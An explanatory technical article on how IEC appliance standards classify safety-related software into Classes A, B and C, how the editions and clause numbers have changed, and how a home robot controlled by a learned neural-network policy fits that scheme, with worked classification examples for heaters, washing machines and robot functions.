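# Software classes in appliance safety standards and robots run by learned policies

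## How appliances came to rely on software for safety, and what a learned policy changes

Household appliances have controls that switch heaters, motors and valves on and off, and some of these controls exist to keep the appliance from hurting anyone. These safety controls were mechanical for most of the history of the washing machine and the electric iron, but software now usually performs their function. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes international standards for electrical products, sorts this software into Classes A, B and C and requires more evidence when a failure would have worse consequences. A trained neural network that controls a home robot's movements can also hurt people, but it doesn't fit neatly into these classes.

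### From the metal strip to the program

A bimetal thermostat contains a strip made of two different metals bonded face to face. One metal expands more than the other when heated, so the strip bends as it warms. At a certain temperature, it pulls two electrical contacts apart and the heater turns off. When the strip cools, it straightens and the contacts close again.

The same strip can serve as a thermostat or a thermal cut-out. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Household and Similar Electrical Appliances* (2024), which reproduces the IEC's appliance standard without deviations, defines a thermostat as a device that keeps a temperature between limits during normal operation, and a thermal cut-out as a device that limits the temperature during abnormal operation and has a setting the user cannot alter. An iron has a thermostat to keep it from scorching the shirt, and a cut-out in case the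 thermostat's contacts weld shut.

Mechanical interlocks are just as direct. In a simple washing machine, closing the door pushes a latch that closes a switch in the motor's supply line. When the door is open, no current can reach the motor, whatever the rest of the machine is doing.

These parts fail too, mostly by wearing out. According to *What Product Development Teams Need to Know* (2026), a guide from the testing company Intertek, laboratories used to judge them with fixed test programs. They put each part through a mechanical endurance test and measured how far its operating point deviated or drifted. This is a sensible way to test parts whose shape and material determine their behaviour.

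A microcontroller is a small computer on a single chip. Its processor carries out instructions one after another. The processor contains registers, a few storage cells that hold the numbers it is currently using. One register, the program counter, tracks the processor's place in the program. Program memory, usually flash, keeps the instructions when the power is off. Working memory, or RAM, holds values that change, such as the latest temperature reading. A clock sets the speed at which the processor runs. Input and output pins let the chip read buttons and sensors and send signals to other parts.

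To switch off an overheating element, this chip has to get several things right in order:

1. A sensor turns the temperature into a voltage.
2. A converter turns the voltage into a number.
3. The processor compares that number with a limit from program memory.
4. If the number is too high, the processor changes the voltage on an output pin.
5. A relay or transistor responds to the pin and disconnects the heater.

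The bimetal strip opened the heater's circuit itself, but the microcontroller only sends a weak signal to another component, which opens it. Intertek counts this indirect control among the changes that made the old tests inadequate. Operating the relay a million times would not reveal a corrupted number in the microcontroller's memory.

Manufacturers accepted the longer chain because the chip also does many other jobs. Electronic Design's *Safety Matters In Home Appliance Design*, an article by an engineer at the chip maker Cypress Semiconductor, cites touch controls and elaborate displays in refrigerators, washing machines and coffee makers. Once a washing machine has a chip to run the wash, using it to monitor the temperature as well adds little cost.

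### Functions and faults

A control function is one job that a control does, such as limiting a heater's temperature or keeping a door locked while the drum spins. One microcontroller may perform a dozen of these functions, and an assessor gives a class to each one rather than to the whole machine. *Electronic Design* puts home appliances under Class B, a common shorthand that is a little misleading because the same washing machine may also have a display that nobody relies on for safety. The list of functions also keeps growing. For example, the washing-machine part of IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* has requirements for programmable circuits that limit how many heaters and motors run at once.

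IEC's *Amendment 1* (2004) introduced the term "protective electronic circuit" for an "electronic circuit that prevents a hazardous situation under abnormal operating conditions", and the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted uses the same wording. Such a circuit is the electronic successor of the thermal cut-out. A note to the definition allows parts of the circuit to serve ordinary purposes as well, so the chip that times the rinse may also guard against fire. An IEC interpretation sheet on an earlier edition requires the software in such a circuit to be Class B or Class C.

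When a control detects a fault, it should enter a safe state, usually by removing power from the load. In a washing machine, this means turning off the motor and heater and keeping the door locked until the drum has stopped.

Faults come in two kinds, and much of the later argument depends on the distinction. A random hardware fault is a physical failure or disturbance that arises at an unpredictable time. Electronic Design gives the example of a washing machine in which the pin that reads the start button shorts to the supply voltage. The code is correct and reads the pin accurately, but the short makes the button appear pressed, so the program may start the motor while someone has a hand in the drum. A self-test, a routine the microcontroller runs during use to check its own parts, can catch this fault by forcing the pin to a known level and checking whether it reaches that level.

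A systematic fault is an error in specification, design or code that recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Suppose a programmer times a washing machine's drum with an ordinary load and sets the door to unlock twenty seconds after the spin motor stops. A drum full of wet towels coasts for longer, so the door unlocks while the drum is still turning. Every machine of that model will do the same with the same load. A self-test will pass, because the memory and clock are working and the chip is executing the program exactly as written. To find the fault, someone has to test the twenty-second delay on a real drum full of wet towels.

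The two kinds of error therefore call for different remedies. According to Intertek, a software evaluation checks for measures that prevent systematic errors and measures that detect random ones. Developers prevent systematic errors through discipline in how they specify, write, test and change the program, while the appliance checks itself for random errors for as long as it is in use.

### Two standards and three classes

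IEC 60730-1 covers automatic electrical controls, such as the thermostat, timer or electronic board that a manufacturer buys or designs for its appliance. These controls respond to conditions like temperature, pressure, time, liquid level or acceleration. The standard's Annex H contains the requirements for functional safety, which is a control's ability to detect a hazardous condition reliably and respond to it correctly.

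IEC 60335-1 covers the whole appliance, including its wire insulation and its stability on the floor. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2025), the current consolidated text, covers battery-operated appliances and includes Annex R for evaluating software. Separate "part 2" standards add to or modify it for particular products. Annex R overlaps heavily with the software annex of IEC 60730-1. In an application note, the chip maker Texas Instruments says that the microcontroller self-test requirements in the American version of Annex R come almost entirely from IEC 60730-1.

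The division of labour matters because a control maker may not know what its board will control. Intertek notes that IEC 60730-1 does not explicitly require a hazard or risk assessment. The standard for the end product may require one, or may itself specify the hazards that a control must mitigate.

In IEC 60730-1 the classes are, in brief, with examples from Renesas' *IEC/UL 60730 Functional Safety for Home Appliances*:

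- Class A: nobody relies on the function for safety, as with a room thermostat.
- Class B: the function prevents unsafe operation of the equipment, as with a laundry machine's door lock.
- Class C: the function prevents special hazards such as explosion, as with an automatic burner control.

IEC 60335-1 words them differently, and the difference can change the result for a borderline function.

Clause 4 of IEC 60335-1 sets a broad duty that appliances must function safely in normal use "so as to cause no danger to persons or surroundings", even when people are careless. The clause adds that an appliance generally achieves this by fulfilling the relevant requirements, which a laboratory checks with the relevant tests. This is reasonable for a kettle or a toaster, because the requirements draw on decades of experience. However, the introduction to the 2025 text says that an appliance that meets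 the letter of the standard does not necessarily meet its safety principles if examination and testing find other features that impair safety.

### What a learned policy is

A learned policy is a trained neural network that turns what a robot senses into motion commands. The inputs are typically camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, often with a plain-language instruction such as "put the cups in the sink". The outputs are numbers that specify how fast each wheel should turn, where each joint should go next, and how far the gripper should close. The network produces new commands many times a second, sometimes as a short sequence covering the next moment of movement.

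In symbols, at time $t$ the policy computes

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, g)$$

where $o_t$ stands for the images and joint positions, $g$ for the instruction and $a_t$ for the command. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers, commonly millions or billions of them.

Training sets the weights. In the most straightforward method, imitation, people steer the robot by remote control through a task again and again while a computer records what the cameras saw and what the operator commanded. The training program then adjusts the weights, a little at a time, to reduce the gap between the policy's commands and the operators'. One simple measure of that gap, over $N$ recorded moments, is

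$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(o_i, g_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

Developers also use other measures, and some then train the policy further with reinforcement learning, in which the robot or a simulation of it tries the task and the program strengthens whatever behavior earned a higher score. But the imitation formula has no term for harm, so the policy learns from imitation to avoid spilling hot water on people only to the extent that the operators avoided it in situations similar enough to the one it faces.

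In the washing machine's program, a line of code decides when the door unlocks. An assessor can find that line, ask why it allows twenty seconds, and reject it. The code that runs a learned policy has no equivalent line. It fetches an image, multiplies numbers by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function, and repeats the process through many layers. This code can be identical before and after training, and identical in a robot that sets a table and one that knocks the plates onto the floor. The difference is in the weights, and no single weight represents a rule such as keeping the kettle away from the edge.

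Nobody can tell from a learned policy's code what the robot will do in a given kitchen. Testers can show the policy pictures of that kitchen and record its commands, which gives useful evidence, but only about the pictures they tried. If someone moves the lamp or leaves a child's cup on the hob, the input is new. The network will still compute a command, as it does for any image it receives, unless its developers have added something that makes it stop.

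A bad command from such a network resembles a systematic fault in that the error was there when the robot left the factory, and the same input will produce it again if the computation involves no random element. But the washing machine's fault violated a requirement that someone could have written in one sentence, that the door stay locked until the drum has stopped. For "tidy the kitchen", nobody has a complete list of the right movements for every arrangement of objects and people, and the difficulty of writing one is a large part of why developers train a policy. The 2004 amendment defines a dangerous malfunction as "unintended operation of the appliance that may impair safety", but with a learned policy it is hard to say which operations anyone intended, beyond the general wish that the robot should do the task and hurt no one.

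### A wheeled robot with one arm

A home robot might have a wheeled base, one arm and a gripper. Its learned policy runs on a large processor of the kind that runs an operating system and many other programs at once. The processor receives the camera images and joint positions and sends the policy's commands to motor controllers. These smaller circuits feed current to each wheel and joint until it reaches the commanded speed or position. A separate microcontroller, which runs no part of the policy, can cut the drive power to the motors.

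A designer might reasonably assign the safety functions to the separate microcontroller and build it much like the guard in a washing machine, with self-tests and a defined safe state. A washing machine is generally harmless with its power off, but a robot arm that loses power while holding a pan of hot soup may sag unless it has a brake, and even with a brake the soup can still burn someone.

The standards leave some room for unfamiliar products. IEC 60730-1 can apply, so far as reasonable, to controls designed on new principles, though additional requirements may be necessary. The introduction to IEC 60335-1 makes similar provision for appliances of new design. It calls for countries to consider what counts as normal operation, whether the appliance works attended or unattended, who is likely to use it, and specific risks such as hazardous moving parts. These considerations are also useful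 for assessing a robot arm. However, the scope of IEC 60335-1 generally does not take into account children playing with the appliance. This exclusion is harder to accept for a mobile robot, which can approach a child, than for an oven, which stays in place.

Now suppose someone asks the robot to clear the table, and it carries a pan of soup over a toddler's head and tips the pan. The memory, the clock and the network's arithmetic are all correct, and the motor controllers follow their commands at an ordinary speed. The policy has chosen a dangerous action, meaning a command that it computes without any execution fault but that leads to harm in the situation at hand. A self-test doesn't detect the problem because it checks only for execution faults.

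What does a Class B or Class C assessment establish about this robot, and what must the people who build and approve it show by other means?

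## Finding the edition that applies, and how the rules developed

Anyone classifying the robot's software must first work out which editions apply, because IEC renumbered the clauses of IEC 60730-1 in 2022, countries adopt new editions at different speeds, and IEC 60335-1 and IEC 60730-1 cite each other by date. Under the 2020 edition of IEC 60335-1, a dated reference means only the edition cited, and an undated reference means the latest one. So when IEC 60335-1 cites IEC 60730-1:2013, a newer edition of IEC 60730-1 changes nothing for the appliance maker until IEC amends the citation.

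It is easy to open the wrong edition of IEC 60730-1 without noticing, because the same clause number can cover different subjects in different editions. The endurance tests are in Clause 17 of the 2010 edition but in Clause 19 of the 2022 edition, where Clause 17 covers manufacturing deviation and drift.

### The first software rules

In the United States, Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing and standards organisation, wrote two standards that are still cited in certification work. UL 991 covers tests of safety-related controls that use solid-state devices, which switch current without moving contacts. UL 1998, from the 1990s, covers software in programmable components. Roughly, an assessor uses UL 991 to test how a control behaves when its electronics break or suffer interference, and UL 1998 to judge how developers wrote and checked the software and how the software copes with a failing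 chip.

IEC put its own software requirements into Annex H of the controls standard, which was then IEC 730-1. In 1997, IEC added 60000 to the numbers of all its standards, so IEC 730-1 and IEC 60730-1 are the same standard. A document that cites "IEC 730" probably predates the change. The annex covers faults inside the chip, which researchers were already studying before it was written. IEC's *Automatic electrical controls* (2026), a standard for motor-starting relays that reprints the current general text, still lists in its bibliography a 1979 conference paper by Abraham and Thatte on how many faults a microprocessor's test programs catch. Those programs checked whether the processor was computing correctly, as self-tests do today.

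The appliance standard took longer to deal with software. IEC published the fourth edition of IEC 60335-1 in 2001 and, according to its catalogue, amended it in 2004 and 2006. The 2004 amendment introduced the concept of a protective electronic circuit, which assessors could use to decide which software they needed to examine. A 2007 interpretation sheet dealt with the class of that software. The 2010 edition has a normative (binding) annex on software evaluation, Annex R, which is about fourteen pages long.

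### The 2010 revisions

IEC revised both standards in the spring of 2010, starting with the controls standard in March. Two of the changes in that standard, *Automatic electrical controls for household and similar use* (2010), are important for software. IEC added techniques from IEC 61508-3 to clause H.11.12, on controls that use software, and a "first and second fault approach" to clause H.27.1, on functional safety.

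IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, and its third part covers software. IEC's list of changes doesn't explain why IEC borrowed from it, but the need was clear enough, since self-tests cannot find systematic faults such as the washing machine's mistaken twenty-second delay. The current Annex H has separate tables of techniques for software architecture, module design, coding, module testing, integration testing and final validation. However, the IEC relay text lists IEC 61508-3 only in its bibliography, not among its binding references, so a control can meet Annex H without meeting IEC 61508.

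The second change is about faults that accumulate. Suppose a washing machine has two relays in series with its heater, and one of them welds shut. Nobody notices, because the other relay still turns the heater on and off. A year later the second relay welds shut too, and nothing can turn off the heater. An assessor who introduces one fault at a time into a machine with no other faults would never see this. Under a first-and-second-fault approach, the assessor also checks whether the control detects the first fault and, if it doesn't, what a second fault would do.

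The fifth edition of IEC 60335-1 followed in May 2010. It changed the functional safety requirements for programmable circuits, including those for software validation, the final check that a program meets its safety requirements.

### Appliances on the network

IECEE's *IEC 60730-1:2013* (2013), a catalogue entry from the IEC's certification system, dates the fifth edition of the controls standard to 19 November 2013. By then manufacturers were connecting appliances to outside networks, and the next round of rules largely addressed what could reach the appliances through those connections.

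Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2018) describes the changes in the American version of the standard, including new requirements for "smart enabled" controls and remotely actuated functions. External signals must not interfere with a control's protective functions. If a smart enabled control combines operating and protective functions, the assessor must evaluate it as a protective control. The second rule is a reason to keep ordinary tasks off the microcontroller that cuts the robot's drive power, since each added task makes the protective control larger and harder to assess.

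The sixth edition of IEC 60335-1, published in September 2020, added the management of external communication software to Annex R and revised the communication requirements in Tables R.1 and R.2, which list the faults that software must control. It also added Annex U, which covers unauthorised access and failed transmissions over public networks.

Each of these changes added to the earlier rules without replacing them, and each addressed a problem that appliance makers already had. A modern assessment still covers the chip faults that concerned engineers in 1979, along with development methods from 2010 and network threats from 2020.

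### The texts in force in late 2026

The current controls standard is the sixth edition of IEC 60730-1, *Automatic electrical controls*, which IEC published on 19 September 2022. IEC's catalogue abstract misprints the number as IEC 60703-1, so a search may miss it. The standard's scope distinguishes functional safety from inherent safety, which broadly means that the control itself doesn't shock or burn anyone.

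IEC reorganised the standard around this distinction. In 2010 Annex H was titled "Requirements for electronic controls" and held most of the material specific to electronics of any kind. Its title is now "Requirements related to functional safety", and IEC has moved much of the general material on electronics into the main clauses. For instance, the main clause on immunity to electromagnetic disturbance grew from less than a page in 2010 to about nine pages in the 2026 relay text. The table of acceptable measures, meaning the techniques the standard accepts for detecting each listed fault, is now Table H.2.

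The 2022 edition may not remain current much longer. IEC (2022) gives it a stability date of 2026. IEC's technical committee 72 (TC 72), which is responsible for controls, leaves the contents unchanged until that date and then reconfirms, withdraws or revises the standard. The committee based its August 2026 relay standard on the 2022 edition, so it was still using that edition two months ago.

For three years the appliance standard did not refer to this edition. IEC 60335-1:2020 cited IEC 60730-1:2013 by date, and it continued to do so until technical committee 61 (TC 61), which is responsible for appliances, published Amendment 1 at the end of October 2025. In that amendment IEC replaced the old citation with IEC 60730-1:2022. It also defined several software terms for the first time in the appliance standard:

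- Partitioning is a technique for splitting software into modules with different functions and defined interfaces.
- Software separation is the separation between software functions that can interact through defined data interfaces.
- Safety-related software implements safety functions in a safety-related system.
- Non-safety-related software serves functional purposes.
- Communication software enables remote communication through public networks.

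A note to the second definition gives physically separate microprocessors on independent hardware as one example, which describes the home robot's large processor and its small guard quite well. The next two definitions fit the robot less well. If the designer relies on the guard for safety and on the learned policy only for doing the dishes, the policy is non-safety-related software, even though it moves the arm.

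Amendment 1 also adds clause 22.63, which shows how an assessor gets from a hazard to a program. It applies to appliances with a door, shutter or filter that keeps harmful light away from the user. The assessor opens the door and checks that no harmful light gets out. If an electronic circuit prevents the exposure, the assessor repeats the test with component faults, one at a time, and then with electromagnetic disturbances. If that circuit is programmable, its software must control the faults in Table R.1 and be evaluated under Annex R. The assessor reaches the software only because someone first identified a hazard and a circuit that prevents it. Someone will have to identify both for the robot's moving arm too.

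### Which edition a country uses

IEC standards take effect nationally when a country or region adopts them. For IEC 60335-1:2020, the committee recommended waiting 12 to 36 months after publication so that manufacturers and laboratories could prepare.

In Europe, the standards body CENELEC approved the 2022 controls standard without modification in January 2024 and issued it in October as EN IEC 60730-1:2024. National committees had until 25 April 2025 to implement this edition (IEC, *Automatic electrical controls*, 2024), but CENELEC set no date for them to withdraw conflicting national standards. Adoption by CENELEC doesn't by itself give a standard legal force under EU product law. The European Commission must also cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal, so a manufacturer should check for that citation separately.

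The American transition is slower. The US version is UL 60730-1:2024, also a sixth edition, and Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2026) gives its effective date as 31 October 2028. Products that are already certified can stay certified, but if the manufacturer changes one after that date in a way that needs new evaluation or testing, it must go through a full evaluation to the sixth edition. Intertek's notice for the previous edition listed the changes clause by clause over twelve pages. The new notice is a single page with no such list, which suggests that IEC rearranged the text thoroughly. American reports with the old clause numbers will remain in circulation for years.

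Two linked standards can date from very different years. In May 2023 the Bureau of Indian Standards circulated a draft that adopted IEC 60335-1:2020 and listed the Indian standards to substitute for the international ones it cites. The substitute for IEC 60730-1 was an Indian standard from 1999, so a manufacturer who followed the draft literally would have combined a 2020 appliance standard with a controls standard that predates the 2010 revisions.

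Which edition applies to an appliance also depends on its part 2, the standard for its type. The sixth edition of IEC 60335-1 can be used only with parts 2 that IEC based on that edition. If several parts 2 cover an appliance's functions, each one applies to its own function as far as is reasonable, according to IEC's introduction to that edition. So if the home robot also vacuums the floor, the part 2 for vacuum cleaners could govern the vacuuming, but that would not settle what governs the arm. This question matters more in the United States, where UL 60335-1 applies only in combination with a part 2.

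For a robot within the scope of IEC 60335-1, a manufacturer can't use a general standard such as IEC 61508 instead, because the appliance standard takes precedence over generic standards on the same subject.

### Old and new clause numbers

Much of the published guidance from chip makers and laboratories still cites Table H.11.12.7, the older table of acceptable measures from which Tables R.1 and R.2 of IEC 60335-1 derive. The following table matches the references a software assessor is most likely to need. IEC itself replaces Clause 7 with Clause 5 in Amendment 1, but the other rows match clauses by heading and subject, so individual requirements within those clauses may have moved or changed.

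| Subject in IEC 60730-1 | Older editions | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Information the manufacturer must provide | Clause 7 | Clause 5 |
| Controls using software | H.11.12 | 9.12 and H.9 |
| Protective controls | 11.13 | 9.13 |
| Acceptable measures for faults | Table H.11.12.7 | Table H.2 |
| Fault assessment of electronic circuits | H.27.1 | Clause 13 and H.13 |
| Manufacturing deviation and drift | Clause 15 | Clause 17 |
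| Endurance | Clause 17 | Clause 19 |
| Immunity to electromagnetic disturbance | Clause 26 and H.26 | Clause 25 and H.25 |

The same annex letter can also refer to different content in different standards. Annex R of IEC 60335-1 covers software evaluation, but Annex R in the 2026 relay text lists American national differences. In American versions, a clause number containing "DV" marks a national difference, so that clause number does not appear in the IEC text.

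### Machine learning

The five software terms in Amendment 1 do not include a trained model, and machine learning does not appear in any heading in the contents list of the August 2026 relay text, including the tables of Annex H. This is limited evidence, because a clause may cover more than its heading shows and a committee may work on a subject for years before publishing anything. Before settling on an assessment plan, a robot maker can check whether TC 61 or TC 72 has begun such work using IEC's online publication search, which covers current projects as well as finished standards and can sort them by committee.

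## Deciding whether a function is Class A, B or C

The class of a function depends on what happens to people when it fails and on what else would protect them, so an assessor can't tell the class from the code. The same few lines that compare a temperature with a limit might be Class A in a room thermostat and Class C in a sealed water heater.

### The procedure

An assessor can work through the appliance one function at a time:

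1. List every control function, including those that seem trivial.
2. Suppose that one function fails while everything else works. It may do nothing, act too late, or act when it shouldn't.
3. Write down the worst harm that could reasonably follow.
4. Look for any other protection that would still prevent the harm, and then suppose that it has failed too.
5. Assign the class from the definitions in the standard that applies, and record the reasons.

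If the function that fills a washing machine with water never opens the inlet valve, the clothes stay dry and nobody gets hurt. If it never closes the valve, water overflows inside the cabinet and may reach live parts, so the worst harm is an electric shock. Some machines have a float switch in the base that cuts power to the valve when water collects there, so it takes two failures to hurt someone instead of one.

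In Step 2, people tend to picture a function that stops working and forget about one that works at the wrong moment. The home robot's guard, for example, might fail to cut the drive power, but it might also cut the power while the arm is holding hot soup.

For step 3, the introduction to IEC's consolidated appliance standard of 2025 gives a reasonable but incomplete checklist: electrical, mechanical, thermal, fire and radiation hazards, both in normal use and in abnormal situations that can be expected in practice. Other hazards can matter too. CENELEC's *Safety of household and similar electrical appliances* (2016), a collection of European rulings on the appliance standards, includes one from 2000 on the heading "Toxicity and similar hazards". Under that ruling, "similar" means other hazards that may apply but that the standard does not cover.

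A 2006 ruling in the same collection is closer to the robot's case. Under it, full protection is not suitable for some dangerous moving parts, such as a sewing machine's needle or a kitchen machine's tools, because the appliance needs them for its main function. A robot's gripper is similar, since it could not pick anything up if it were fully enclosed. More of the protection therefore has to come from control functions, which makes the list in step 1 longer.

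### The definitions in the two standards

IEC 60730-1 and the 2007 interpretation sheet to IEC 60335-1 both use the classes A, B and C, but they use different tests to assign them. The table uses the newer IEC 60730-1 wording, which the chip maker Microchip gives in its *Background Information* and Renesas also uses.

| Class | IEC 60730-1 | 2007 interpretation sheet to IEC 60335-1 |
|---|---|---|
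| A | Functions "not intended to be relied upon" for the safety of the equipment | Software used for functional purposes |
| B | Functions "intended to prevent unsafe operation of the controlled equipment" | Failure of the software causes a hazard in the presence of another fault in the appliance |
| C | Functions "intended to prevent special hazards such as explosions" | Failure of the software alone causes a hazard |

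Under IEC 60730-1, the assessor sorts functions by the kind of hazard they prevent. Intertek (2026) assigns functions that prevent fire, electric shock or injury to Class B, and those that prevent special hazards such as explosion to Class C. A Class A function needs no functional safety evaluation, but the control itself must still not shock or burn anyone.

TC 61 wrote an interpretation sheet in February 2007 to clarify clause 22.46 of IEC 60335-1, which deals with software in protective electronic circuits. Under the sheet, the assessor checks that the manufacturer has chosen the right class by considering whether failure of the function could lead to a dangerous malfunction, electric shock, fire, or a mechanical or other hazard. The assessor also considers how many things have to go wrong before that happens.

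Both sets of letters are unrelated to the Roman numerals in the same standards. "Class II" means that an appliance's protection against electric shock doesn't depend on an earth connection, and the appliance's software may be of any class.

Some chip makers' guidance still contains older definitions from IEC 60730-1. In Microchip's *Software Classes*, Class B software includes code to prevent hazards if a fault "other than a software fault" occurs in the appliance. Class C software includes code to prevent hazards "without the use of other protective devices".

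These older definitions give much the same result as the 2007 sheet. If Class B code is there to deal with a jammed motor, someone gets hurt only when the motor jams and the code also fails, whereas a failure of Class C code is enough by itself if there is no other protective device. The sheet probably resembles the older definitions because the appliance standard it interprets drew on IEC 60730-1. IEC's 2006 consolidated text of the appliance standard still cited the 1999 edition of IEC 60730-1 and adapted material from IEC 60730-1 in its Annex R.

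The newer definitions omit the phrase "other than a software fault", so a manufacturer can't use it to argue that programming errors fall outside a Class B assessment. That argument was weak even under the old wording, which described the faults the code had to handle and did not excuse mistakes in the code itself. The newer definitions also apply to control functions, whereas the older Class B and C definitions applied to software. The 2022 edition has the newer definitions in clause 3.21, under the heading ["classes of control functions"], while Microchip's older wording cites clause H.2.21.

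The 2007 sheet has limited status today. It interprets the fourth edition of IEC 60335-1, and BSI, the British standards body, reproduced it in an annex that is only informative. The 2006 text notes that the United States evaluates software under clause 22.46 differently. IEC has since revised the requirements for programmable circuits, and the two interpretation sheets in the 2025 text cover power supplies and batteries.

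In Annex R of that text, Table R.1 lists "general" fault conditions and Table R.2 lists "specific" ones. Engineers commonly treat R.1 as equivalent to Class B and R.2 as equivalent to Class C. For a formal assessment, however, they should choose the table according to clause 22.46 and the relevant part 2 of the edition that applies. The sheet is still useful for reasoning, because it makes the assessor check that a second protection exists.

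### A heater on which the two tests disagree

Suppose a fan heater's only protection against overheating is a microcontroller that switches off the heating element when it gets too hot. If the software fails, the element stays on and the heater may catch fire. The temperature limit is Class B under IEC 60730-1 because fire is an ordinary hazard, but it is Class C under the 2007 sheet because the software failure is enough to cause the fire without any other fault.

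The tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a gas burner has two valves that close when the flame goes out. Software closes the first. A thermocouple heated by the flame holds the second open, so that valve closes without software when the thermocouple cools. An explosion would take two failures, so the burner control would be Class B by the reasoning of the 2007 sheet. But it is Class C under IEC 60730-1, because its purpose is to prevent an explosion.

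The test in the 2007 sheet doesn't cover how severe the harm is, and the one in the IEC 60730-1 definitions doesn't cover whether anything else would prevent it. If both tests apply and give different classes, the stricter class is safer, though it may require a more expensive circuit.

The kind of hazard also depends on the appliance the function is part of. Renesas gives a thermal cut-off as an example of Class B, but puts one for sealed equipment in Class C. Boiling water in a sealed tank can raise the pressure until the tank bursts, while steam from an open tub escapes into the room.

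### How a thermal cut-out changes the class

Suppose the manufacturer of the fan heater adds a bimetal thermal cut-out in series with the element. The cut-out works even if the microcontroller has crashed. How this affects the software's class depends on what the manufacturer still needs the software for.

| Design of the fan heater | IEC 60730-1 | 2007 sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Software limit, no cut-out | B | C |
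| Software limit and cut-out, both needed for safety | B | B |
| Cut-out provides the protection, software only regulates the heat | A | A |

In the design that needs both the software and the cut-out, the manufacturer relies on the software to prevent a fire if the cut-out's contacts weld shut. The software can fail without causing a fire as long as the cut-out works, so the 2007 sheet gives Class B instead of Class C. The class under IEC 60730-1 stays the same because the hazard is still fire.

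If the cut-out provides all the necessary protection, the software serves only comfort and is Class A. The manufacturer can support this by disabling the software limit, leaving the element permanently on, and checking that the heater still passes the relevant tests. IEC 60335-1 covers abnormal operation in Clause 19, and its Annex Q has a flowchart for the order of tests on electronic circuits.

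The 2007 sheet applies only to software in protective electronic circuits. The assessor should therefore first establish whether anyone relies on the circuit for safety, and choose between Class B and Class C only if someone does. Without this limit, the literal wording of the Class B test would cover even software that causes a fire only if both it and a cut-out fail, and almost every thermostat would be Class B.

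Designers of temperature controls can also compare their case with examples in IEC 60730-2-9, the standard for temperature-sensing controls. It has a table of typical classifications and a diagram of a three-stage control system.

### Who decides which functions matter

The procedure depends on the list of functions and hazards, but IEC 60730-1 does not explicitly require a hazard or risk assessment. A control can pass every test of its memory and clock even if nobody has checked that the list is complete.

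For established appliances, the committee that writes the end-product standard does much of the classification, so the manufacturer often starts with a list that others have already debated. According to Intertek, a risk assessment may still be necessary if that standard does not clearly define the safety functions. Many manufacturers use risk-based methods anyway to identify the safety-critical functions and justify their design decisions. The testing laboratory then examines the manufacturer's reasoning.

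The equipment standard or the manufacturer also sets a control's response value, such as the temperature at which it acts, when that value is important for protecting the user or the surroundings. IEC 60730-1 therefore doesn't specify how hard a robot arm may press on a person's hand.

Other committees have dealt with this differently. According to the contents list at Standards.ie, the standard for lamp controlgear (the electronics that run a lamp) has a separate clause on risk assessment, an annex on identifying protective programmable components, and another on classifying risks.

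The robot's manufacturer needs something similar, because a part 2 for vacuum cleaners is unlikely to define the safety functions of an arm. One practical method is to follow the robot through a day in a home, as it charges overnight, opens drawers, carries hot food, passes people on a stair landing and meets a visitor who has never seen it. At each point, the manufacturer can list what could hurt someone and which function is supposed to prevent it. Self-tests will not reveal a hazard that is missing from this list.

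### Eight functions

The table below applies the procedure to five familiar functions and three from the home robot. Each function's class depends on the other protection listed in the third column, so a laboratory could classify the same function differently in another design.

| Function | Worst harm if it fails | Other protection assumed | IEC 60730-1 | 2007 sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room thermostat | Uncomfortable room | Thermal cut-out in the heater | A | A |
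| Washing machine door lock | Hand in a spinning drum | Bimetal delay that keeps the door locked for a while | B | B |
| Heater temperature limit | Fire | None | B | C |
| Motor overload protection | Overheated windings and fire | Thermal protector in the motor | B | B |
| Gas burner control | Explosion | None | C | C |
| Robot battery cut-off | Battery fire | Separate protection circuit in the battery pack | B | B |
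| Robot arm force limit | Crushed hand | None | B | C |
| Robot emergency stop | Robot keeps moving while someone is in danger | None | B | C |

The motor overload function is classified in the same way as the fan heater's software limit. It is Class B if the motor needs both the software and the thermal protector to pass its tests, but it can be Class A if the protector alone is enough.

The battery cut-off is a borderline case. It disconnects a lithium-ion battery before the voltage, current or temperature leaves the cells' safe range. The table gives fire as the result of a failure, but a damaged cell can also burst. An assessor who counts a burst cell as an explosion would have a good argument for Class C under IEC 60730-1.

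The arm force limit is the most interesting row. It stops the arm when it presses too hard, so its failure matters only if something makes the arm press too hard in the first place. If the cause is a broken motor controller, the crushed hand requires two faults, and the force limit looks like Class B under the 2007 sheet. But the learned policy can command the same push while every part of the robot works correctly. Then the failure of the force limit is the only fault, and the function is Class C. (The class of the policy itself is a separate question.)

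Similar reasoning applies to the emergency stop. A person may press it to stop a dangerous action that the robot's policy computed without any fault, so the table lists it as Class C too. In a washing machine, there would usually be another fault by the time someone pressed the stop. The designer can avoid the question by making the button disconnect the drive power directly, without software, as the door switch does in a simple washing machine.

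### Common mistakes

Each function needs its own class, but people often give one class to the whole product. A manufacturer who treats the robot as Class A because it only does housework will miss the force limit. A bought part doesn't determine a function's class either. Renesas supplies sample programs to support Class B, but a manufacturer can run them on a chip whose most important function is Class C. Under a 1998 ruling in CENELEC's collection, controls that comply with the European version of IEC 60730 must also meet the applicable requirements of the appliance standards.

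A function can also become protective when another part fails, which is easy to overlook. A washing machine's drain pump normally just empties the drum, so its software looks like Class A. But if grit jams the inlet valve open, neither the software nor the float switch can close it, because cutting the valve's power doesn't move the grit. Only the drain pump can then keep the water away from live parts. If the manufacturer relies on it for this, the pump's control function needs a higher class.

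In the robot, one function can depend on another even when nothing has broken. Suppose the guard needs a time $t$ to stop the arm after it touches someone. An arm moving at a constant speed $v$ travels

$$d = vt$$

before the guard acts. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the arm travels 2.5 centimetres at 0.25 metres per second and 10 centimetres at 1 metre per second, plus whatever distance it needs to brake. The longer distance could trap a hand against a wall before the force limit has any effect. A designer may have added a speed limit to stop soup from spilling and classified it as A. If the force limit works only at low speed, people rely on the speed limit for their safety as well. The introduction to IEC 60335-1 makes a similar point about appliances whose functions fall under different parts 2: the assessor takes into account the influence of one function on the other.

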